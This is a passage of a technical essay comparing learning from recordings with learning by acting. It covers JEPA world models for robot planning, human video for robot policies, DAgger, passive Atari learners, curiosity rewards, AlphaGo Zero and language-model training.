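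### Adding actions to a video model

The recordings come from DROID, a public dataset in which people steered a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, by remote control. Assran and colleagues used about 23,000 of them, including failed attempts, and trained on clips of 16 frames at four frames per second. In each frame, three numbers give the gripper's position, three give its orientation, and one gives how far it is open. The action between two frames is the change in these numbers. The model received no information about what the operator was trying to do or whether the attempt succeeded.

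Assran and colleagues froze the encoder, so training on the robot data could not change it. The encoder turns each frame into 256 lists of numbers, one per patch. The predictor, a transformer with 300 million parameters, receives the lists for the frames so far, along with the arm's states and actions, and predicts the lists for the next frame. Training reduces the absolute difference between this prediction and the encoder's output for the real next frame. Collapse is not a danger, because the frozen encoder gives fixed targets. For part of its training, the predictor continues from its own prediction instead of a real frame, as it must when planning more than one step ahead.

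### Planning towards a picture

V-JEPA 2-AC has no policy and receives no reward. A person gives it a picture of the desired result, such as the gripper holding a cup, and a program searches for actions that should lead there:

1. The encoder turns the current camera picture and the goal picture into representations.
2. The program draws 800 random candidates, each a short sequence of actions.
3. For each candidate, the predictor computes the representation that those actions should lead to.
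4. The program keeps the candidates whose results are closest to the goal and draws new ones around them. After ten rounds, it takes the average of the distribution it has arrived at.
5. The robot carries out the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

In symbols, the program looks for

minimise over a₁, …, aₙ: ‖ P(a₁, …, aₙ; z₀, s₀) − g ‖₁

Here P is the predictor, z₀ the representation of the current picture, s₀ the arm's current state, g the representation of the goal picture, and n the number of steps in the plan. This is the model-predictive control that LeCun recommends in place of reinforcement learning. Repeated planning makes up for rough predictions. In one test, the arm had to move 10 cm along one axis, and the formula gave its lowest value for a movement of about 5 cm in the right direction. A robot that moves 5 cm and then plans again still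 reaches the goal.

### Results in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID, and collected no new training data there. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 policy that imitates recorded robot actions. Each result below is the average of 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
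| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo was trained on over a million robot recordings and then on all of DROID, far more robot data than V-JEPA 2-AC had. The table is therefore good evidence that a model can do simple tasks in a new place after a small amount of training with actions. It is a poor guide to how hard the tasks are, because the robot succeeded more often at picking up a box than at grasping one, even though picking up a box includes grasping it.

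In the second laboratory, Assran and colleagues also tried planning with the video generator Cosmos, after training it on DROID. It reached the target position in 80% of trials and grasped the box in 20%, but it never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC completed pick-and-place tasks there in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Planning one action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. Because the program also tried ten times as many candidates with V-JEPA 2-AC, each prediction was about 150 times faster. Some of Cosmos's failures may come from the smaller number of candidates, so the comparison is better evidence about the speed of its predictions than about their accuracy.

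Neither comparison shows how much the million hours of video contributed. Octo differs from V-JEPA 2-AC in almost every respect, and Cosmos learned from 20 times as much video. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect by adding V-JEPA 2's representations to an otherwise unchanged robot policy. When the task was to put a real yellow bowl on a plate, the policy with these representations beat the original, even though it was trained on only a fifth as many recordings.

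V-JEPA 2-AC also needed a good deal of help from people:

- **Camera position.** The predictor has to work out from the picture which way the arm will move when it receives a given command. This is often impossible, because the robot's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked.
- **Sub-goals.** For pick-and-place, a person supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The person had therefore done the long-range planning.
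- **Time.** A full pick-and-place attempt takes 18 steps, so at 16 seconds each the robot spends nearly five minutes planning.

People also chose every action in the training data. When V-JEPA 2-AC controlled the arms in the two laboratories, it used each new picture to pick the next action, but its parameters did not change. It therefore never ran an experiment of its own, in the sense of trying an action to learn from the result. In the terms of this debate, it learned only by observation, first from video and then from people's interventions. The failed attempts in DROID probably helped by adding variety to the actions.

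### Longer plans and larger models

Planning further ahead is hard for two reasons. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, and each predicted step builds on the errors of the one before. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, put a limit on the damage from prediction errors. They define regret as the difference between the probability that the best possible actions reach the goal and the probability that the planned ones do. For a plan of T steps, they prove that

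average regret ≤ 2Tc√R

where R measures the world model's error on its worst action and c is a constant that depends on the data. A plan twice as long doubles the limit, and R has to fall to a quarter to bring it back down. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible result, and it concerns a slightly different training method from V-JEPA 2-AC's. It is also only an upper limit, so real planners may do much better.

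One remedy is to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions at once, instead of one step at a time. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) does this directly from the starting picture. On average over four tasks, it succeeded more often than LeWorldModel, the step-by-step model it was based on, and it reduced planning time from about 34 seconds to 16.

Another remedy is scale. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept V-JEPA 2-AC's basic design, with a frozen encoder and a predictor that takes actions as input. They trained predictors of between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 types of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as training computation grew, and models with lower error also planned better. On a real Franka arm, larger models succeeded more often at grasping, lifting, and pick-and-place, with only a single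 picture of the final result as the goal. The smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, and only models with 2 billion parameters or more reliably kept the gripper closed.

In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations succeeded at object-handling tasks in which the robot can't simply move closer to the goal picture at every step. This suggests that V-JEPA 2-AC needed sub-goals partly because it was too small. Zholus and colleagues found that performance improved steadily with model size when the encoder was V-JEPA 2.1, but not when it was V-JEPA 2. This may be because V-JEPA 2.1 is much better at representing which things are where in a picture.

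RoboJEPA used 6,692 hours of action data, more than a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC. That is still a small fraction of the video used to train its encoder, so it is fair to say that it learned "mostly by watching". But the "small amount of interaction" is now thousands of hours, many of which people spent steering robots.

### Predicting the effects of actions

Success at a task is indirect evidence that a model accurately predicts the effects of actions, because a planner only has to rank candidate actions roughly right and can correct a bad move at the next step. Vakalis (2026) tested the predicted effects directly in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*.

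Most of the audit concerns LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels and actions, without first learning from a large collection of video. Vakalis trained three copies on recordings of a simulated running cheetah, and chose one quantity to test, the speed of the cheetah's torso after five steps. The audit had three stages:

1. **Is the current speed in the representation?** Vakalis trained a linear formula to read the speed from the encoder's output for real frames, and then checked it on new ones.
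2. **Can the formula detect real effects?** From one starting state, the simulator ran several different actions. The formula had to recover the resulting differences in speed from the real frames at the end.
3. **Does the model predict those effects?** The model received the same starting state and the same actions. Vakalis applied the same formula to the model's predicted end states and compared the differences with the real ones.

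Only models that pass the first two stages go on to the third. Otherwise, a bad result in the third stage might only mean that the formula couldn't determine the speed.

The scores below are R² values. In the last two columns, a score of 0 means the prediction is no better than assuming the actions make no difference. PreJEPA is a family of action-conditioned predictors built on DINOv2, the frozen image encoder. In Finger Spin, the quantity is the speed of a hinge that a simulated finger turns.

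| Models | Current speed | Effects, read from real frames | Effects, read from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, cheetah (3 copies) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, cheetah (5 copies) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| LeWorldModel, Finger Spin (3 copies) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On the cheetah, all three copies of LeWorldModel represented the current speed, but they predicted the effect of actions on speed worse than a planner that ignored the actions would have. The predicted change in the whole representation pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, but the part that carried the speed pointed in an almost unrelated direction and was about twice as large as it should have been. An ordinary measure of prediction error, averaged over the whole representation, would not have revealed this problem.

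PreJEPA, whose design is closest to V-JEPA 2-AC's, avoided this failure, but it predicted effects close to zero, so it barely outperformed a model that ignored the actions. Two of the three copies on Finger Spin, however, predicted part of the effect. Every model performed worse than the formula applied to real frames.

LeWorldModel had done well in an earlier, simpler test on the same cheetah. Vakalis measured how accurately each model predicted a set of quantities after a series of actions, rather than the difference the actions made. LeWorldModel's error was less than half that of TD-MPC2, a world model trained with the task's reward. This is consistent with the later result, because a cheetah that is running fast will probably still be running fast five steps later, whatever it does with its legs. A model can therefore predict the cheetah's speed well and still be wrong about how its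 leg movements affect that speed.

Training with rewards did not solve the problem either. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2. The largest was among the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting the results of its actions, and its score on the running task collapsed. So the audit is not evidence that learning from rewards works better than learning by prediction.

Vakalis checked predictions of only one quantity, five steps ahead, in each of two simulated tasks, and did not test whether the errors made a planner fail. A linear formula can also miss information that a more flexible one would find, and on the cheetah it detected the real effects only weakly. The audit did not include V-JEPA 2-AC or RoboJEPA, whose success at picking things up shows that they predict at least some effects of their actions. But it shows that a model can represent the present well and have a low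 prediction error, and still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly.

### Learning from people's hands

Many roboticists use video without a world model. They record video from cameras worn on people's heads, estimate the position of the hands in each frame, and train a policy to imitate the hand movements as if they were recorded actions. The method resembles OpenAI's for Minecraft, but uses hand-tracking software instead of a model that predicts which keys were pressed. The policies are usually vision-language-action models, which take in camera pictures and a written instruction and output movements.

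In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested how much such video adds. The researchers chose four situations that the company's robot data did not cover and filmed three to five hours of people handling each one. They then trained the company's π0.5 model on a mixture of this video and robot recordings of the most similar task.

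| Situation shown only in human video | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new kinds of object from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The robot already knew how to pick up eggs and put them in cartons, and from the human video it learned to sort them into different cartons by colour. For the dresser and the eggs, the video was nearly as useful as a similar amount of the robot's own data, but for the table the robot's own data was clearly better. Data from a different type of robot arm also helped with the table, though less than the robot's own data. Human video thus seems to be roughly as useful as data from another kind of robot.

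Human video helped only models that had already learned from varied robot data. A model without this training gained nothing from the video, and neither did one trained on a quarter of the variety. As the variety increased, the model's representations of human and robot scenes began to overlap. The better-trained models made more use of human video, which is in tension with an earlier argument by Levine, a co-author of the paper, that substitutes for robot data lose value as models become more capable. But the study varied the robot data rather than the size of the model, and its results are consistent with Levine's view that human video supplements robot data instead of replacing it.

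It also reverses the order that LeCun proposes, since the model learned from robots first and from people afterwards. Other work has had success with his order. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a policy at Nvidia on 20,854 hours of first-person video with estimated hand movements, and then on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each task, such as sorting cards or drawing liquid into a syringe. The average score for completing a task rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 after 20,000. The error in predicting hand movements in new videos followed

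error = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

where D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative error at 20,000 hours, so the unit is presumably thousands of hours. Each doubling of the video removes the same amount of error, about 0.002. The improvement is predictable, but going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours buys no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000 did.

Zheng and colleagues also needed data connecting human movements to a robot's. They recorded 50 hours of people and four hours of a robot doing similar tasks at a table, with matching cameras. After training on this as well, the robot could fold a shirt in 88% of trials and unscrew a bottle cap in 55%. It had seen one robot demonstration and about 100 human ones for the folding, and the same for each bottle. It failed if the researchers left out either the large collection of video or this smaller set.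 The Physical Intelligence result may differ because Kareer and colleagues had only 14 hours of human video. The robot's hand may matter too. Zheng and colleagues used one with 22 joints, which can copy a person's fingers much more closely than a gripper can.

Later studies in 2026 found similar trends:

- *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) increased the video in four steps, from none to 7,831 hours, and kept the robot data the same. Success on four real tasks rose at every step.
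- *HumanScale* (2026) found that robot action error fell with the logarithm of the amount of video, from 100 to 5,000 hours, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.
- *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a system called Dyna-2, whose developers extended the approach to a million hours and reported better results on robots.

Researchers disagree about how useful an hour of human video is compared with an hour of robot data. In *HumanNet* (2026), a model first trained on 1,000 hours of human video did as well as one first trained on 100 hours of robot data, and slightly better on some tasks, which suggests that ten hours of video are as useful as one hour of robot data. *HumanScale* compared equal numbers of hours, and its full title says that human video can outperform robot data. The two papers used different videos, robots and models, so the usefulness of human video probably depends on all three.

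Video of people can also contain behaviour that robot demonstrations leave out. In *VLA-JEPA* (2026), a policy trained partly on human video opened its gripper and tried again after a failed grasp. Two of Physical Intelligence's policies did not try again, because the robot data contained no second attempts. The paper attributes the difference to learning when to try again, rather than to new knowledge of physics.

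### Fingers and touch

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two types of policy on between 1% and all of about 1,850 hours of human video, with the same robot data each time. More video consistently improved predictions of where the robot's wrist should go, by 10% to 20% over the whole range. It did not consistently improve predictions of how the wrist should turn or where the fingertips should be. Yuan and colleagues suspect that hand-tracking errors blur these small movements, and that human and robot fingers have to adjust differently once they touch an object.

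With a hundred times as much video, the success rate on simulated kitchen tasks after further training rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of policy and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so either rise, of about 13 successes, could be luck, though both types improved. The variety of the video mattered more than the amount. Replacing a mixture of sources with a similar number of hours from a single dataset made the error in wrist position about three to six times as large.

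V-JEPA 2-AC's results fit this pattern, since it succeeded in every reaching trial but only a quarter of its attempts to grasp a box. Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) tested how much this missing information matters by training a model on video of hands and objects, along with a limited amount of touch data. A planner using that model's representations grasped and lifted an object in 43 of 50 attempts, compared with 27 of 50 when it used V-JEPA 2.1's. In one scene where only the touch-trained version succeeded, the V-JEPA 2.1 version squeezed with 8.9 newtons, above the researchers' limit of 8, and still didn't lift the object high enough.

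## What a learner gains by acting for itself

A robot that has learned from people's movements will eventually reach a position that no person in its data was in, with its gripper a little too low or the cup already tipping. A learner that acts for itself collects data about its own mistakes and can choose what to look at next. Both benefits would remain even if footage made it clear what causes what.

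### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a program learns to steer a car by copying recordings of an expert driver, and at each step it has a small chance of choosing the wrong action. After one mistake, the car may be close to the verge, where the expert never drove. The recordings don't show what to do there, so the program is likely to make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error can therefore grow with the square of the length of the drive.

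Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compared such a copier with a learner that gets corrections in the situations it reaches itself. A drive has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1 point. On average, each learner loses at most this much more than the expert:

- **Copier**, wrong with probability e in the situations the expert reaches: eT²
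- **Corrected learner**, wrong with probability e in the situations it reaches itself: ueT

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty for the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake adds one point and the expert can recover at once, u is 1.

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the copier's average loss is at most 0.001 × 100² = 10 points, and the corrected learner's is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. A copier that gets everything wrong after its first mistake would finish about 90% of drives without a mistake and be lost for about half of each remaining drive, for an average loss of 4.9 points. That is still almost 50 times the corrected learner's limit. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the copier's loss but doubles the corrected learner's.

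If a single wrong action can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, in which case the two limits are equal. Correction therefore helps most when mistakes can be undone, which is also when practice is safest.

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to get the lower limit, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. The expert drives, and the program trains on the recording.
2. The program drives, and the expert notes what the right action would have been in each situation it reaches.
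3. The program trains again on all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved that one of the resulting versions reaches the lower limit, apart from a constant, if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods. The program's own actions take it into situations the expert had not been in, and the expert supplies the right answers for them. The program doesn't seek out these situations deliberately, and it never learns from a reward.

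The two limits make the advantage look clearer than it is, because e is measured in different situations in each. Being right 99.9% of the time is harder near the edge of the road than in the middle. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also questions whether learners that consult an expert need less data, since better algorithms and proofs for copying might close the gap.

For robots, the problem can be worse than these limits suggest. The limits apply when each action is either right or wrong, but a continuous action such as a steering angle is never exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a copier's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system it controls is stable.

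### Two networks and one set of controls

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran a counterpart to the kitten carousel experiment in Atari video games. They trained two networks of the same design to estimate the total future score the player would get after taking each possible action now. An agent using such a network usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one.

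Only the active network's choices controlled the game. A store held its latest million steps, and both networks trained on the same samples from that store, in the same order and with the same method. Training lasted 200 million steps of play. The researchers regularly tested each network by letting it play alone, without learning from those games.

Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn to play well from data that were good enough for the active one. Exceptions included Pong, where most actions have no lasting consequences. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

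Boredom may have affected the passive kittens, but it can't explain the passive network's poor play, which Ostrovski and colleagues attribute to gaps in the data. Suppose the active network has learned to move a paddle left, towards the ball. It rarely moves right in that situation, so both networks have to estimate the value of moving right from other situations. If the active network overestimates that value, it moves right, misses the ball and learns from the miss. The passive network can't try the move during training, so its own overestimate remains and it misses the ball repeatedly in the test.

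In a harsher version, the researchers copied a network that already played well. One copy stopped learning and kept playing, while the other trained on the resulting data. The second copy's play soon collapsed in all but the easiest games, even when it was trained only to predict the scores that followed the first copy's actions. It learned to predict them accurately for the actions in the data, but its estimates for rare actions were badly off.

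The experiments also tested what makes the passive network's shortfall smaller or larger:

| Change | Passive network's shortfall |
|---|---|
| The active agent takes more random actions | Substantially smaller |
| The passive network trains on a larger store of past play | Mostly just appears later |
| The passive network trains more on the same data | Larger |
| The passive network learns from the active network's own targets | Slightly smaller |
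| 10% to 20% of the training data come from the passive network's own play | Substantially smaller |
| Half of the training data come from its own play | None |

A learner can therefore get most of its data from someone else, as long as some of the data records the results of acting on its own judgement. These networks had to judge actions and had records of both actions and scores, so the result doesn't show that predicting video fails in the same way.

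### Choosing what to see

Suppose a box 10 cm deep, with its weight unevenly spread, tips off a shelf once a certain length hangs over the edge. Watching ten random placements narrows that length to a range of about 1.7 cm on average. A learner who chooses the placements can start in the middle and halve the range each time, leaving about 0.1 mm after ten. Both learners know that the overhang causes the fall, so the gain comes only from skipping placements whose result is already clear.

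Usually a learner doesn't know in advance which question to ask. One solution is to reward it for curiosity, originally by making the reward equal to its own prediction error. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes agents that had no other reward and still learned to play many Atari games and to get through more than 11 levels of Super Mario Bros.

This reward has a flaw known as the noisy-TV problem. Nobody can predict the next frame of television static, so the prediction error never falls and the learner keeps watching. Adding a noisy TV to a maze drastically slowed the agents' learning, though some eventually learned to reach the goal reliably. Things hidden from view or too complicated for the model have the same effect as static.

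One way to keep a curious agent from fixating on noise is to have it ignore whatever it can't affect, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this fails if the agent has a remote control that changes the noisy TV. LeCun advises that an agent should try actions whose results it can't predict with confidence. This has the same weakness unless the agent can tell randomness from what it hasn't learned yet. A JEPA may have some protection, because its representation can leave out the TV's static.

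An older remedy rewards learning progress:

- **Reward for surprise:** error before training
- **Reward for progress:** error before training − error after training

Both errors are measured on the same observation, before and after the model trains on it. Training doesn't help a model predict static, so on average the reward for watching static disappears.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several rewards in a simulated world of 900 cells. Half of the cells each show a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while the others show a new random pattern on every visit. The learner moves from cell to cell for 35,000 steps, and its score is its average error in predicting the fixed patterns, the only ones it can learn.

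| What the learner is rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells it has seldom visited | 5.59 |
| Learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar positions, as measured by a separate network | 2.22 |
| Prediction error above the estimated unavoidable error | 1.86 |
| Prediction error above the true unavoidable error | 1.74 |

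A model that predicts mid-grey for every pixel has an error of 7.07, so the learner rewarded for prediction error learned nothing useful about the predictable half. The learner rewarded for learning progress avoided the trap but did worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to its reliance on one noisy observation at a time. Their own method, in the second-to-last row, trains another network to estimate the error that will remain in each cell however long the model trains.

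Bhaskara and Wang's method brought the error below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 with the reward for unfamiliar positions and 34,400 with learning progress. It therefore needed about 40% to 60% fewer steps. Choosing actions badly was worse than choosing them at random, but the world is tiny, and a random walk does well in it because nothing blocks the way. They have not yet tried larger worlds.

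*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports better results with a different measure of progress. In a test with pictures of handwritten digits, its rewards for predictable and random changes both fell to zero after about 150 steps. An earlier method designed to resist noise took about 400 steps and rewarded the random changes more until then.

### Learning Go from its own games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games. In 2017, Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, announced a successor that started from random play and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

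1. A network reads the board and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. A search uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which usually leads to better move probabilities, π.
3. The program plays a game against itself, using the search to choose every move.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z, the actual result of the game.
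5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The training loss is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the possible moves, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. To explore, the program also chose its first 30 moves of each game partly at random and added noise to the search, so that it could try any move.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

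Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games. They tested both networks on games between professionals:

| | Trained on human games | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network was stronger at first and better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was defeating it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught network was better at predicting the winner, which suggests that it judged positions more accurately, even in games between people.

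One network learned from amateurs' games and the other from a search that improved along with it, so part of the second network's advantage may come from better examples rather than from choosing its own moves. A learner that only observed AlphaGo Zero's games would also have had better examples than the amateurs provided, although those games would not have existed if the program had not played.

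Starting from human games gave no lasting advantage. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games and some hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11.

The program needed 4.9 million games, which would take someone playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Like AlphaProof, it could practise safely and with few resources per attempt, and it also needed the exact rules of Go for its search. Silver and colleagues' result therefore shows how much a learner can gain by acting when each action takes almost no resources.

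### Broad recordings and small corrections

A supporter of learning from recordings could answer that the copier and the passive Atari network did badly because their data lacked variety, rather than because they had no control over it. Good evidence supports this. The passive network did better when the active one acted more randomly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* finds that expert data with good coverage prevent errors from compounding, even in unstable systems. Earlier researchers had also trained agents to play Atari games well from fixed recordings. Ostrovski and colleagues think this worked because those recordings covered all 200 million steps of another agent's training rather than the latest million.

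This kind of variety also determined how well LeJEPA recovered the joints of a simulated arm. But someone has to produce it. For a driving program, that means recording cars near the edge of the road and how drivers steer them back. Dupoux and colleagues argue that no training set can be large enough, because the real world keeps changing and always contains cases the data missed.

A model can instead adapt a little while it is in use. *AdaJEPA*, by Wang, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues (2026), does this with world models that, like V-JEPA 2-AC, plan towards a goal picture. Before each new round of planning, the program makes one small adjustment to the model's last layers to reduce its errors in predicting the five most recent observations. This needs no reward or expert, and adds at most 0.03 seconds to each round.

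The main test is a simulation in which a program pushes blocks of various shapes into position. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of one shape succeeded in 28.1% of attempts without adaptation and 60.8% with it. A model trained on 16,000 recordings without adaptation reached only 43.5%. So a few observations the program made during the task improved its success rate more than 15,000 extra recordings did.

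Even with adaptation, the program did better when its recordings covered more shapes. With 16,000 recordings in either case, it succeeded with unfamiliar shapes in 51.9% of attempts when the recordings covered four shapes and in 45.8% when they covered one. Adapting helped little when the researchers coloured the block red, probably because the model relied on colour to tell the block from the target.

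One would expect the program to improve because it learns what its actions do. Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GOALPOST*, found that this is mostly not the reason. For each round of planning, they compared the predictions of the adapted and original models for the same candidate actions. They split the difference into a shift δ that was the same for every candidate and a remainder that varied with the action. The shift can't teach the planner how one action's result differs from another's. Since a planner measures the distance from a predicted result ẑ to a goal g, adding δ to every prediction is the same as moving the goal:

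‖(ẑ + δ) − g‖² = ‖ẑ − (g − δ)‖²

An archer whose arrows all land to the left can do the same by aiming further right, without learning anything about the wind.

On four of the block shapes, adaptation raised the success rate by 25.4 points, from 34.1%. Adding only the shift to the original model achieved 94% of this gain, and keeping only the remainder achieved none of it. Random shifts of the same size did not help, and reversing the shift made things worse, so the shift contained information from the program's own recent actions. When Zou and colleagues made the adjustments four times as large, the model's predictions for other recordings became clearly worse, but the gain rose to 29.9 points.

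The remainder mattered more in other tests. Across 32 settings with three world models, adding the shift always helped, but removing it took away most of the gain in only 18. In the main test, at least, the program gained from acting much as DAgger's learner does, by correcting errors in the situations where it made them. It learned little about the effects of its actions, which is consistent with Vakalis's finding that world models can predict those effects badly.

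AdaJEPA also discards its adjustments to the model after each attempt, so it makes the same initial errors on the next one. According to Zou and colleagues, a later method called JEPA-TTT keeps its adjustments, which is closer to the continual learning that Sutton has in mind.

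## Language models: trained on text, then by trial and error

Both sides of the dispute can cite language models as support. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is the self-supervised learning that LeCun recommends. The trial and error that follows is closer to the experience that Silver and Sutton want. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of his "bitter lesson", the claim that methods that scale with computing power eventually beat those that build in human knowledge. Language models scaled enormously, but by training on text people had already written.

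### Why text is unusual passive data

Pretraining is passive because nothing the model predicts changes the text it sees next. Developers track it with log-perplexity, measured on text the model has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens, and a perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many other methods in modern AI mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from training such a predictor.

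Text differs from most passive data because people have already picked out what was worth recording, as Levine points out, and because they often recorded experiments along with the reasons for them. For example, someone in the house with the dead light switch might write, "I disconnected the switch and the light still came on at dusk, so it must be the timer." That sentence contains an intervention, its result and an explanation. A camera in the hall would have recorded a person with a screwdriver and, some hours later, a light, but not that the switch had been disconnected or what the person concluded.

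### Learning to experiment from someone else's records

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a program could learn to experiment by imitating an expert's recorded actions. Their simplest test had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them in each round. The expert set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. It then received the goal of making one variable as large as possible and used its results to choose the best intervention. The learner was trained only to predict the expert's actions.

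In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the learner act in systems where D was the main influence on E. It experimented, found the new link, and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's better than four simpler rules did, such as following correlations or repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value of the goal variable. In another version, only five of ten variables mattered in each round, and a cue showed which five. The learner experimented on the right ones even when it had never seen that combination.

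The learner had used the records to learn a procedure for finding causes. The woman with the notebook could do the same with an electrician's reports on a hundred other houses. She wouldn't learn how the lamps opposite are wired, but she would learn to force each lamp on in turn once she had the key. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy, because the learner collected the missing experimental data itself while in use. In a follow-up test, observing alone at that stage was not enough.

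In a harder task with pictures, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the learner was not told which of these properties determined the reward. It could use a magic wand to change one property of an object, then pick the object up to see whether it earned the reward. During training, it also had to predict sentences explaining the results, for example that shape determined the reward and that this object was the only square one. Learners trained without the explanations did not master the task as readily.

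Explanations also helped with confounded data. In one set of records, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which property mattered. Learners that had predicted explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and likewise for texture.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text. They gave it four worked examples in which the hidden property was always one of two possibilities, then a new round in which it was a third. Chinchilla could solve the new round only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. They had chosen the examples for how well they worked, so the result shows what such a model can do with well-chosen examples.

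All of these systems were small, and the records came from an expert that experimented almost perfectly. Ordinary text is less helpful. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that data on coding is abundant but much less data demonstrates good research taste. People also tend to publish a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, without the steps that led to it. AI companies have started to pay people to demonstrate these steps. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models.

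### Practising on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning suits language models best when a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem whose solution is known or code that has to pass tests. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
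3. Training makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how far its reward lies from the group's average r̄, divided by the group's standard deviation σ.

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

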